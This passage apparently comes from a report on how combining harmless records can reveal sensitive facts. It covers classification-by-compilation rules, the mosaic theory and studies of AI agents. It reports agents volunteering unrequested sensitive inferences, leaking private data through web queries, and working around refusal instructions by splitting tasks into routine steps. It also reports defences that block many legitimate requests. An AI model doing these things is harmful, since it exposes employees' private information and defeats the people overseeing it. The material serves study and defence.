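False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a model reviews a billion runs and wrongly flags one in every thousand. People would have to examine a million false alarms, which at ten minutes each would take one person about 83 years of full-time work. Raising the alarm threshold shortens the list but misses more real incidents. OpenAI says it is examining the most severe cases first, which is sensible, but if the model underrates a case's severity, a person will see it later.

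### Where better logging would have helped

Better logging was all that was needed to fix the two Copilot faults. Even an attentive security team could not have read a file name or a settings change that the software never recorded.

In the Hugging Face incident, responders would have known sooner which runs to stop if each agent had had its own credential. Separate credentials wouldn't have changed the decision of 27 June, when responders already knew which test was responsible. They needed a rule for when to stop a test and someone to combine their findings with what another team had seen in May.

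A live alert, or logs that were easier to search, might have removed most of the first 55 days of the delay in Australia. No log could have shortened the next 29 days, because OpenAI had already found the incident and hadn't told the people affected. For the posted images, an alert when an agent uploads a file to an outside site would also have helped, and more than a search months later. Some of the images were still online in late September.

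OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now notifies affected organisations immediately. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Kwon as saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Early notices will sometimes be wrong, as the notice about credentials seems to have been, so the company should list in them the records it has not yet searched.

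## Why can a combination be more sensitive than its parts?

A complete log of the staffing briefing would list three sources, each labelled Internal. Someone would still have to decide what label the briefing should have had, which depends on what the three sources disclose together.

### The arithmetic of the briefing

Suppose that 1 in 20 of the company's 10,000 employees work in the same office as the ill author of the survey comment, 1 in 50 have the same profession and 1 in 25 started in the same month. If these facts are independent of one another, the expected number of employees who match all three is:

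10,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/25 = 0.4

The author is already one match, so 0.4 is best read as the expected number of other employees who fit the description. There is about a 67% chance that nobody else fits and a search returns only the author's name. In most of the remaining cases, it returns two names. A briefing that then picks one of them may attribute the illness to the wrong colleague, which is also harmful.

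The agent needed all three sources. The directory lists each employee's office and profession, and the calendar lists starting dates by name.

| Sources combined with the survey comment | Other employees who fit, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 9,999 |
| Starting dates | 400 |
| Staff directory | 10 |
| Starting dates and staff directory | 0.4 |

The same calculation can be done in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Singling out one person among 10,000 takes log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. The office provides 4.32 bits, the profession 5.64 and the starting month 4.64, for a total of 14.6. The surplus of 1.3 bits makes a unique match likely but far from certain. For a 99% chance that nobody else fits, the comment would need one more fact that only about 1 in 40 employees share.

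Real facts about employees are rarely independent. If everyone in the author's profession works in the same office, knowing the office adds nothing, and about eight other people still fit the description. If the author is the only lawyer at a factory, the office and profession identify them without the starting month. A company that relied on averages would therefore underestimate the risk to its most unusual employees, who are the easiest to identify.

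Before the briefing, any employee could read that somebody was ill and that a certain person worked in a certain office. The briefing linked the illness to a name, which none of the three files did.

### Linking, inference and quantity

Database researchers studied this problem in the 1980s, when the US military wanted databases that people with different security clearances could share. In 1996, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues surveyed this research for the government's National Computer Security Center in *NCSC Technical Report*. They distinguish the inference problem, in which users deduce restricted information from data they are allowed to see, from the aggregation problem, in which a collection deserves a higher sensitivity label than any item in it. They use Teresa Lunt's 1989 definition of aggregation, which requires that somebody has explicitly decided that the collection is more sensitive.

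*Linking* joins records that belong together. An employee's name and a salary figure may each be harmless, but the pairing is sensitive. The survey calls this "data association", a term it takes from Sushil Jajodia. *Views for Multilevel Database Security* (Denning, Akl and colleagues, 1987) gives another example, in which Smith, a cartographer, Jones, a driver, and Davis, an explosives expert, all work on a project called Special Deliveries. Each job title can be classified at a low level, but knowing that the three work together may reveal what the project is for.

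Denning and colleagues propose keeping employees in one table, projects in another, and a record of who works on what in a third. The database can then mark only the three revealing rows Secret. This works well when the designer knows in advance where the database will store the sensitive link. The staffing company has no such table, because the link between the illness and the name did not exist until the agent made it.

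*Inference* produces a fact that nobody recorded, sometimes with certainty. In another example from Denning and colleagues, the total weight of a cargo is the weight of each item multiplied by the number of items, so anyone who knows two of these figures can calculate the third. Labeling the total Top Secret is pointless if the other two are only Secret. Their design lets a database find such mistakes by comparing the label derived from the formula with the one the designer requested.

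Most inferences are less certain. Suppose the calendar shows nobody starting after June at an office that usually takes on ten people a month, and the directory shows that the office's building manager has moved to another site. Neither source mentions a closure, but a reader of both might well suspect one. Ashby and colleagues call such cases probabilistic channels, which become a problem once the likelihood of the inference passes an acceptable limit that someone has to set.

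They also list what people can use to make inferences, including column names, missing records, changes over time and common sense. Real adversaries and colleagues can also use information from outside the database, which many researchers had excluded to simplify the problem. Someone who remembers who was away in the spring may recognise the author of the survey comment without opening the calendar.

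*Quantity* matters when many items of the same kind are more sensitive than one. The classic example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each number is harmless but the whole book is classified. Thomas Hinke called this "cardinal aggregation". In a more practical example from Ashby and colleagues, news of one broken circuit is little use to an attacker, but a list of all of them may show that the whole network temporarily depends on a single connection.

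It is difficult to decide when a combination becomes sensitive. *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) refers to a 1982 puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are classified. Nobody could say how to classify a list of 23 silos, or of 498. Ashby and colleagues describe the same problem with army units. A list of combat units would directly disclose the army's fighting strength, but a list of communications units might also allow a fair estimate. They report that some researchers, citing Catherine Meadows, considered rules of this kind fundamentally unsound.

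Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) argued in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* that it should be possible to name the specific secrets in a database that need protection from excessive disclosure. Naming the secrets is a better starting point than limiting the number of items disclosed. For example, an agency may want to hide its total staff, its departments or the names of a few special employees, and each of these requires a different restriction on its telephone book. Once the agency has named the secret, most questions about how many entries to release become questions about what someone could infer from them.

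A combination can be more sensitive than any one of its parts because harm can add up. Leaking 10,000 home telephone numbers is worse than leaking one, even if nobody infers anything from them. Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, considered a rule based on this idea. If a Secret item does 100 times as much damage as a Confidential one, then 100 different Confidential items should together count as Secret. He thought the rule was sound in theory but advised against adopting it, because an employee cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with 60 items and another with 50, and would then hold Secret information without authorisation.

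### The American rule on compilations

The United States has a written rule for such cases, known as classification by compilation. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must meet the order's ordinary standard for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

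This order is still in force. In August 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, cited Executive Order 13526 as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), although Klein's *AI and Declassification* (2024) had reported that the Biden administration planned to release revisions before the end of 2024. The same sentence on compilations appeared in the preceding order. The Federation of American Scientists quoted it in a commentary on 2008 Navy instructions, which told officials to consider compilations because Navy networks and websites held a large volume of data.

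Under the ordinary standard for classifying information, the government must own, produce or control the information, which must belong to a listed category such as military plans or intelligence methods. An official with authority to classify must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, so a large amount of information and a feeling of unease are not enough. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, the official must leave it unclassified.

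The order also affects who can decide whether to classify information. People who summarise classified documents need no classification authority, because they only carry over the existing markings, but they must list their sources if there are several. A new association between unclassified sources has no marking to carry over. An employee without classification authority who thinks they have produced something that needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

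A company can use the same test with its own standard in place of national security. In the staffing briefing, the additional association is between a named employee and an illness, and no single source reveals it. The company can ask what label it would give a document that stated this fact outright. Most companies would choose Confidential or Restricted, so the briefing should have carried that label too. A person can judge one stated fact much more easily than whether three files are "sensitive in combination".

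### The case against classifying compilations

Classification experts disagree about whether compilations should ever need their own label. Quist argues that a compilation should not need one if every item in it, including the item's context, is truly unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. Quist bases this on the "keystone principle" that nobody should be able to divide a secret into parts that are all unclassified. If someone cuts a secret photograph into puzzle pieces, at least one key piece has to stay secret, or anyone could put the picture back together.

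On this view, a revealing compilation suggests that some of its items should already have been classified. The Department of Defense used to classify lists of unclassified research titles because the lists revealed trends in military research. Quist argues that if the trends need protection, the department should classify some of the titles. An adversary who can obtain all the titles can compile the same list, and secrecy that obviously cannot work makes people take the whole classification system less seriously. A Pentagon committee had made a similar complaint in 1956.

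Quist also argues that an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so the damage from any number of them adds up to zero. This is the weakest part of the case. It assumes that the damage from several items is the sum of the damage from each, and that assumption fails when items are linked.

The opposing view is that raising the label of individual items is too disruptive. Ashby and colleagues note that an army needs to keep information about individual units unclassified to function, so it accepts an awkward rule about the complete list. In a similar case in 1982, *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, a reporter asked for readiness ratings for all 168 major combat units. The army's own regulation described a single unit's rating as unclassified at the time. The trial court ordered the ratings' release, partly because different people could have requested them one at a time. The appeals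 court reversed the decision and accepted that the collection was more sensitive than its items. Meanwhile, the army had changed its regulation to classify each rating as Confidential, as Quist's principle would have required from the start.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Quist accepts that officials may classify an association between unclassified facts, but doesn't regard this as classifying a compilation. The current rule requires such an association. The remaining dispute is whether to protect the individual facts or what they reveal together.

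The staffing company should protect both the source data and the briefing. If it had restricted access to the starting dates, following the keystone principle, the agent would have been left with about ten other candidates and could not have named anyone with confidence. But colleagues often know when someone joined, so removing the starting month from the survey comment would be safer. Labelling only the briefing would not stop a curious employee from spending an afternoon repeating the search, but it would stop the company from sending the result to 640 managers, most of whom would never have looked for it.

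Quist's argument about adversaries also applies less well inside a company, because it concerns material that outsiders can already get. No outsider has any of the three staff files, so a leaked briefing would give them a connection they could not have made.

### Does selection or effort add anything?

Two people can compile the same facts into documents of different value. Quist gives the example of a technical handbook in which experts have picked the reliable measurements from a larger number of published ones. Their selection is new information, and officials can classify it if it meets the usual standard. A list of all the distances between a state's cities, copied from public maps, adds only convenience.

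The order of items can also add information. In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), a court let the government withhold a list of policy study titles, including the unclassified ones. The list was chronological and gave dates, so a foreign analyst could have seen which issues worried the White House and when. The court left open the possibility of releasing the unclassified titles in scrambled order.

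Whether effort justifies classification is more contentious. The US government has classified scientific data that an adversary could obtain by known methods, if doing so would take a great deal of work. Quist mentions a guideline of 15 person-years from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. But Quist rejects an exception based on effort for compilations that need only clerical labour, partly by analogy with copyright and trade secret law. Most American courts do not grant copyright for labour alone, and the effort of rearranging public facts does not create a trade secret.

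The analogy isn't very convincing, because copyright decides who may profit from a work, while a classification concerns the harm disclosure could cause. In practice, effort protects people. A fact that takes months to assemble from scattered records is safer than one anybody can look up, even if both are available in principle. This protection disappears when software can assemble the fact in minutes, but the label on the records stays the same.

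The briefing agent also selected what to show managers. It took one comment from a large survey, looked up its author and put the result in a one-page document. A manager who would never have read the survey therefore learned about the illness.

### The mosaic theory and its critics

Courts call this idea the mosaic theory, which holds that harmless pieces of information can reveal something important when combined. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) regards the claim itself as uncontroversial. The dispute begins when governments use it as an argument, typically for refusing a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records.

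The strongest argument for the theory is that the person who releases a document usually sees only that document, while an adversary can keep every document ever released. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), an appeals court wrote that something trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to someone with a broad view. Another court wrote in 1978 that foreign intelligence work had come to resemble building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces. In 2005 US intelligence agencies themselves opened a centre to collect freely available material, including slogans on T-shirts, and other countries probably do the same.

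Klein updates the argument for language models, which can search for patterns across far more documents than a team of analysts could read, including habits in how officials write or redact. Most of a model's guesses might be wrong, but an analyst can discard those and pursue the rest. A document that is safe to release today may not be safe from next year's models, and by then nobody can recall it.

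David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, set out the main criticism of the theory in WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, a 2005 radio interview about a forthcoming article. Almost any fact could become dangerous when combined with some other fact, so the theory can justify withholding almost anything. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, because the supposed adversary and the missing pieces are both unknown. That makes it attractive to an agency that knows its other arguments are weak.

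Pozen's most striking example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government closed a whole group of deportation hearings to the press and the public without examining what each hearing might reveal. The court accepted this, paraphrasing the government's argument that the court itself could not see the mosaic.

The usual reply is that intelligence agencies, unlike judges, know which pieces matter. WNYC Studios' interviewer put this to Pozen, who agreed that courts should defer to agencies but said they should not give up their own review. He pointed to *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, in which a reporter asked for summary statistics on search warrants that the FBI could use without immediately notifying the target. The government argued that the figures would help adversaries adapt. The court examined this claim, found it too weak and ordered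 the release. It was the only freedom-of-information case Pozen knew of in which a court had rejected the mosaic argument.

The argument may be true even though it is impossible to rebut, since an adversary might hold the one missing piece. But the same is true of every document, so this possibility gives no reason to withhold one rather than another. The rule on compilations deals with this fairly well, at least on paper, by requiring an official to say which association the pieces reveal and what damage it would do. A judge can hear the answer in private if necessary. The Federation of American Scientists warned, however, that compilation lends itself to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

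According to Just Security, the government has invoked the theory increasingly often since 2001. Outsiders have difficulty checking how agencies use it. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), a man had asked the FBI for records about its own use of the theory, and the D.C. Circuit found that the FBI had not adequately explained why it treated some files as irrelevant.

The theory can also limit the government. According to emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*, in *United States v. Maynard* (2010) the same appeals court used the government's reasoning to support a mosaic theory of privacy under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. By that reasoning, small facts about a person's movements can together reveal their private life, just as small facts about a state can reveal a secret. It is therefore somewhat difficult to accept the theory for state secrets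 and reject it for personal privacy.

A company faces Pozen's problem on a smaller scale. Any Internal file might be the last piece someone needs to infer something sensitive, so a cautious security team could mark everything Restricted. Employees would then be unable to work, or would learn to ignore the label. Requiring the team to write down the association it fears, such as "links a survey comment to its author", limits the concern to specific risks.

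### When a combination is less sensitive

Combining information can also make it less sensitive. The average number of sick days in an office of 500 people reveals very little about any one of them, although the records behind it may be Confidential. A rule that gives every result the highest label among its sources would restrict the average as tightly as the records. The rule can therefore be too strict, as it is here, or too lax, when a combination is more sensitive than any of its sources.

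Denning and colleagues allow a result to carry a lower label than its sources, but only under an explicit rule that someone has checked. In one example, the weight of each item on a cargo flight is more sensitive than the total, and the database releases the total only if the flight carries more than ten items. In another, the database rounds an object's coordinates from eight significant digits to two. The result's label must still be at least as high as the label of any source data a reader could work out from the result.

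They measure what a reader could work out as the share of uncertainty that the result removes:

(H(x) − H_y(x)) / H(x)

Here H(x) is the reader's uncertainty about a secret x, in bits, and H_y(x) is the uncertainty that remains after the reader sees the result y. A value of 0 means that the result reveals nothing about the secret, and 1 means that it reveals the secret exactly. The company could apply this to a summary that repeats the survey comment but leaves out some details. Suppose the secret is who wrote the comment, and the reader has the staff directory. If the summary gives only the office, about 500 candidates remain and a third of the initial 13.3 bits of uncertainty is gone. If it also gives the profession, about 11 candidates remain and 74% of the uncertainty is gone.

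Denning and colleagues do not set a threshold for how much disclosure is too much, but they note that a threshold of 1 would count only exact disclosure. Few employees would accept that threshold, because it would treat a summary as safe even if it narrowed the author down to two people.

Totals can reveal one person's data in a simpler way. Suppose one report gives 31 sick days for an office of 20 people, and another gives 11 for the 19 people other than the office manager. Each total covers more than ten people, but subtracting one from the other shows that the manager took 20 sick days. Whether a total is safe depends on which other totals the reader has, so the company needs a record of what it has released.

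A summary that omits details avoids some of the problems of a redacted document. Klein points out that a black box over a name shows how long the name is, and that the surrounding text helps a reader or a model guess the name. Two Canadian oversight bodies instead replace the secret passage with a short general description in brackets. However, readers of a summary can't see what the original contained and may not trust the people who shortened it. Klein also considers replacing whole documents with summaries, but expects that the public would then demand more.

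Under the American order, if only a small part of a document is classified, officials should move that part to an addendum whenever feasible so that the rest can circulate more widely. The staffing company could similarly send managers the totals and keep individual cases in a Restricted annex for the personnel department.

A total that protects every individual may still disclose something about the group. The warrant statistics in *Gerstein* named nobody, but the government objected that they would reveal how often the FBI used a particular power. At the staffing company, the average for each office would hide who wrote the comment, but it might show that one office has twice as much sick leave as any other. The company might reasonably want to keep that figure from a competitor or a newspaper, even though no single employee's record contains it.

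## How much do AI agents add to the risk from aggregation?

Before AI, any employee with access to the three staff files could have found out who wrote the survey comment. This seldom happened, because somebody had to want the answer and spend an afternoon looking for it. Agents can combine information with little effort, and they do so even when nobody has asked them to.

The result can appear in the agent's answer or in the series of search queries it sends to outside services. Someone can also piece it together by questioning several agents that each disclose a little. Researchers have tested all three cases, mostly with invented data.

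### The price of a profile

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that assembles a profile of a stranger from public web pages. It starts with a full name and an employer or university. It writes search queries, discards unpromising results, reads the rest and keeps a list of facts, which it uses to write the next queries. After each round, it looks for conclusions that no single page contains.

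The researchers tried it on 30 authors of computer science papers, who had all consented, and compared it with human experts.

| Who searched | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |

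The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person. If a human expert earns $30 an hour, 18 minutes of work costs about $9, or 59 cents per fact, compared with about 3 cents for the agent. The agent's list also contained about seven false statements per person, which a reader could not easily identify.

Academics leave an unusually large public record, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, who checked their own profiles. The GPT-4.1 version took six minutes per person and found about 68 facts, 92% of them correct. From one volunteer's posts about cafes and restaurants, it inferred a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a likely income bracket, all of which the volunteer confirmed. But the accuracy figures cover every fact on the list, including those the agent copied from a homepage, so they don't show how often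 the conclusions it draws by combining information are right.

Chen and colleagues found that a standing instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks almost never stopped the agent. They tested the instruction on four models at four stages of the process. It never stopped the agent in 15 of the 16 combinations, and stopped it 6.9% of the time in the other. Each step looks like routine office work, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page, so the purpose is clear only to someone who looks at all the steps together.

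Finding the author of an anonymous comment is harder, because the search doesn't start with a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a method for matching pseudonymous accounts by what people write. A model extracts clues to identity from each account's text, software finds accounts with similar clues, and a model compares the best candidates. In the most successful test, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none of them when held to the same accuracy. With full internet access, an agent also identified users of the Hacker News forum, a job that would take a human investigator hours.

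The low cost of using an AI agent mainly changes who is at risk. Few people would spend hours identifying an ordinary colleague from an anonymous comment, but a company or an intruder could use an agent to try to work out who wrote each comment in a staff survey.

### Conclusions nobody asked for

Nobody wanted the staffing briefing to name the author of the comment. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how often agents volunteer unwanted conclusions like this. In their opening example, an employee asks an agent to prepare an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It then writes in the report, which goes to the employee's manager, that the employee may be looking for another job.

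Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, has 1,000 invented tasks that follow this pattern. Each task has to meet three conditions:

1. The conclusion is sensitive.
2. No single tool result supports it.
3. At least two results together do support it.

The agent can choose from six tools and needs between two and five of them. Every result it needs contains information for the task and one fragment of the sensitive conclusion, so the agent can't complete the task without reading the fragments. It can still complete the task without stating the conclusion. There is no attacker. The tools return stored results, so every model gets the same evidence from the same tool.

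Six models completed an average of 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The disclosure rate ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It was higher when the conclusion depended on five sources (93.4%) than when it depended on two (78.7%), although one might expect more sources to make the conclusion harder to infer.

In one task, the user asked the agent to check whether an anonymised record matched an identity file. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B read the same two results, and both did what the user asked. GPT-5.4 only confirmed the match, but Qwen3-32B added that a code in the record referred to custody and a court outcome.

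Reasoning before answering lowered disclosure from 89.4% to 81.4% in the four models that Qiao and colleagues tested with and without it. An instruction to include only what the task required lowered disclosure further, to 69.8%, but task completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. Additional training of Qwen3-32B reduced disclosure from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of 500 tasks.

In 11% of the runs with reasoning, the conclusion appeared in the model's written reasoning but not in its answer. A company that stores this reasoning in its audit trail, as investigators would like, may therefore store a sensitive conclusion that the agent left out of its answer.

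Every task in TOP-Bench contains a trap, so the 88.6% doesn't measure how often agents leak secrets in ordinary office work. Nobody knows how common such traps are in real work, and Qiao and colleagues say that the benchmark doesn't estimate this. The score is also the same whoever reads the answer, although telling employees that they seem to be job hunting is much less harmful than telling their manager. And an answer counts as a disclosure if it clearly implies the conclusion, so a model that lists the fragments side by side could fail without having drawn the conclusion.

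Models scored the tasks, but people reviewed 30% of them and agreed with the models' judgements on completion and disclosure 90.3% of the time. An error rate of about 10% could move the result by several points, but it couldn't turn a high rate into a low one. The lack of a human comparison is a more serious gap. A hurried human assistant preparing the same expense report might also mention the recruiter, and without data on how often people do this, the benchmark can't show how much of the risk comes from using an agent.

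### What a search provider can read

An agent can give information away while it works, even if its answer is discreet. Suppose the briefing agent searches the web for the usual recovery time from the illness mentioned in the comment, then for the notice rules in the author's profession, then for temporary staff near the author's office. The search provider receives all three queries in order, though it has never seen the survey.

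*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella et al., 2026) measured this kind of leak with 1,001 research tasks. Each task is a chain of questions in which the answer to one leads to the next, and most chains alternate between a fictional company's private documents and public web pages. In one example, an agent needs to find out how much online traffic grew in 2020 at a grocer called Lee's Market. It searches the web twice without success, then finds the answer, 15%, in a private file. Its next web query is about something else but includes "15%". Someone who reads all three queries can guess that online traffic at Lee's Market grew by 15%.

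The adversary in these tests is a model that sees only the web queries, in order. Gurung and colleagues count a leak if the adversary recovers at least part of a private fact, either by answering a question about the company or by making a claim of its own. Among six open models, the leakage rate ranged from 9.7% for Gemma4-31B to 42.9% for GPT-OSS-20B. Gemma4-31B also solved the most tasks, so an agent can perform well with relatively little leakage.

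Instructing agents to avoid revealing private information in web queries reduced Gemma's rate from 9.7% to 1.9% but made no difference to StepFun-3.5-Flash, which stayed at about 40%. Where the instruction helped, it seems to have done so mainly by making the agent search less.

Training a model only to succeed at the tasks increased leakage. After this training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, solved 59.3% of the chains instead of 48.7%, but its leakage rate rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. It also sent almost twice as many web queries, 7.4 per chain instead of 3.8, which gave the adversary more information. Two other small models showed the same pattern. This is worrying because developers normally train agents to succeed at tasks, and nothing in that training discourages revealing queries. A version that was also penalized for leaks had a leakage rate of 6.5% and solved nearly as many chains.

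The main figures include partial matches and cases in which the adversary knew which question to answer. On the strictest measure, which required the adversary to state a private fact correctly without that hint, the rate was 11.7% before the training for success and 17.1% after. Leakage rates were higher when Claude Opus 4.7 was the adversary and judge. On a sample of 100 chains, they were 52.0% before training and 75.7% after, compared with 38.3% and 49.7% for the original adversary on the same chains. A better model may later infer more from queries that seem safe today, and a search provider may still have those queries.

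Some of this leakage comes from single queries rather than aggregation. Before training, 42.9% of Qwen3-4B's web queries named the company, and a query that contains both a company's name and a private figure reveals the information by itself. Removing names that the agent had seen in private files cut the leakage rate from 34.0% to 11.6% without reducing success. The remaining leaks are harder to stop, since a filter that inspects one query at a time would probably miss many of them.

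Gurung and colleagues call their test a stress test because the adversary sees every query from one task and no others. A real search provider might receive queries from thousands of employees through one connection and would first have to separate them by task. This would be easier for an intruder in the company's own query log if the log grouped queries by run, as a good audit trail does.

### One questioner and several agents

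A company may give each department its own agent, with access only to that department's files. This follows the usual advice to limit what each agent can read, but a person can still question each agent and combine the answers.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this with 119 invented scenarios. In one, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, a second has purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. A questioner learns that a customer named John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and concludes that John is worried about his heart. Each scenario also has a harmless version, in which the questioner needs to combine answers for a legitimate purpose.

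The questioner was Qwen3-32B, which received a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask for. The test therefore measures what a well-prepared attacker could achieve, not whether an attacker would find the plan alone. Three models took turns as the answering agents, with six levels of protection. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of harmful attempts that failed, and the second is the percentage of harmless ones that succeeded. An ideal defence would score 100 on both.

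| What the answering agents did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned about each question alone | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also had a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also had the history of earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimated what the questioner knew and wanted | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
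| Voted several times, each agent on its own | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Shared their histories and voted as a group | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

In the first row, Qwen's two figures add up to 100, and so do Gemini's, so the questioner succeeded just as often with harmful requests as with harmless ones. Patil and colleagues call the failed attempts "blocked", but these two models probably weren't protecting anything, and the questioner failed for ordinary reasons about a third of the time. GPT-5 did distinguish between the two kinds of request, even without help.

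The strongest protection often made harmless requests less likely to succeed. When Gemini's agents tried to work out the questioner's aims, 96.6% of harmful attempts failed, but only 52.9% of harmless ones succeeded, down from 65.9%. An office whose agents refused or spoiled almost half of all legitimate requests would soon switch the protection off. In the group vote, any one agent could block an answer, yet harmless requests succeeded at least as often as without protection. Patil and colleagues conclude that voting gives the best balance, but when the success rate for harmless requests and the failure rate for harmful ones are averaged, it scores highest only for Gemini. For Qwen and GPT-5, a simpler defence scored slightly higher, although with 119 scenarios such small differences could easily be due to chance.

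The history of earlier questions made a large difference to GPT-5 and almost none to Qwen. An agent needs both a record of what the questioner has already learned and the ability to use that record. In the group vote, the agents also have to see one another's records. That requires logs that identify the same questioner across departments, which a company with shared accounts doesn't have.

Longer conversations also give a questioner more details to combine. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) gave each agent access to an invented person's private details and had pairs of agents talk about tasks such as negotiating with a landlord. Across 4,410 pairings of people and tasks, agents disclosed up to three times as much inappropriate information in six turns as in one, though average rates stayed below 5% of the details an agent should have withheld. The study counts single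 disclosures and doesn't test what someone could infer by combining them, but an agent that leaks one detail per conversation can still supply all the details needed for such an inference over a month.

### Would newer models be safer?

TOP-Bench tested the most recent models in these experiments, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, but stronger ones have come out since. The newest model Patil and colleagues tested was GPT-5, and Gurung and colleagues tested only open models as agents. A company choosing an agent in December 2026 therefore can't take that agent's risk directly from any of these tables.

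Some results are encouraging. GPT-5 resisted harmful questions much better than the other two models in its test, reasoning reduced disclosure in TOP-Bench, and the most successful agent in MosaicLeaks leaked the least. But the results with Opus 4.7 suggest that more capable models are also better at finding connections. In TOP-Bench, GPT-5.4 did only about two points better than the average, even though it is much more capable than a model like Qwen3-32B.

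Sharma and colleagues found that models that shared more of the information a task required also shared more information they should have withheld. Llama 3.1 8B disclosed only 0.8% of the inappropriate details, largely because it shared little overall, including just 24.5% of the necessary details. They regard this link as a structural feature of current agents. MosaicLeaks is evidence against that view, because training with a penalty for leaks removed the link in its experiments, at least for small models and one kind of task.

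Better models will probably be more discreet if developers train and test them for discretion, but there is little reason to expect this without that work. Testing is still patchy, and Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that follows an agent through all its data sources and outputs under a single privacy policy. Testing the staffing briefing's agent would require one, because the agent reads files, may search the web, keeps notes and sends email. A test of only one of these activities could show an improvement while missing a decline in another.

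### What US officials have said

Military officials raised the problem before any of these experiments. In 2024, an audience member at a Pentagon symposium asked Navy Captain Xavier Lugo what would happen if language models combined unclassified data and unintentionally revealed classified information. Lugo led Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's group for studying generative AI. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*, he had already answered the question about five times that day.

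Lugo couldn't officially say that aggregation by AI was a problem, but was fairly confident that it could happen, because aggregation already happened without AI. Models worked faster and could reach more material. Lugo's examples were scraps of operational information that together show where a unit will be and when, and maintenance manuals that reveal more in combination than the military wants. Lugo also doubted whether anyone could trust a model's output to be real. This creates a difficulty for classification officers, because a model may produce a plausible secret that is false, and classifying a true one confirms it to everyone who learns of the decision.

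The task force was working on a classification guide for language models and helping with guidelines for the whole government. Since then, the government has pushed hard to give AI more data. In a January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, gave its branches 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data at all classification levels so that more of it could be opened to AI. The same month, the Navy told all its commands to move to a common AI service, GenAI.mil, by the end of April. CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026) reports that the service can search uploaded documents and handle controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not classified.

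On 30 March 2026, ISOO (2026) issued guidance on using AI with classified and controlled unclassified information. Its main rule bars employees from entering such information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to any environment without the required approval. The notice also advises agencies to involve their information security and classification staff before they allow such information on any AI system.

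Neither the notice nor ISOO's summaries of its later notices, up to 4 November, mention compilation or aggregation. The notice does require agencies to follow the existing executive order, so the rule on classification by compilation applies to text from an AI system as it does to text from an employee. But a rule about inputs doesn't cover sensitive combinations of permitted inputs. If an assistant on an approved system reads ten unclassified maintenance reports and works out which ships can't sail, every input was allowed, but somebody still has to recognize that the answer may need classifying.

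## Can a sensitivity label follow information through an AI summary?

Rules about what an AI system may read don't determine how its output should be handled. One remedy is *information-flow control*, which attaches labels to data, carries them through each computation and blocks any flow that breaks a policy. It tracks where information came from and how restricted the sources were, but not what the result reveals.

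### Labels, order and join

Most versions use a *lattice*, a structure that Dorothy Denning described in 1976. Its labels are ordered by how restrictive they are, and A ⊑ B means that B is at least as restrictive as A. Information may flow from a source labelled A to a destination labelled B only if A ⊑ B. Any two labels also have a join, A ⊔ B, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data derived from two sources takes the join of their labels.

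With a company's usual four levels, the order is:

Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Confidential ⊑ Restricted

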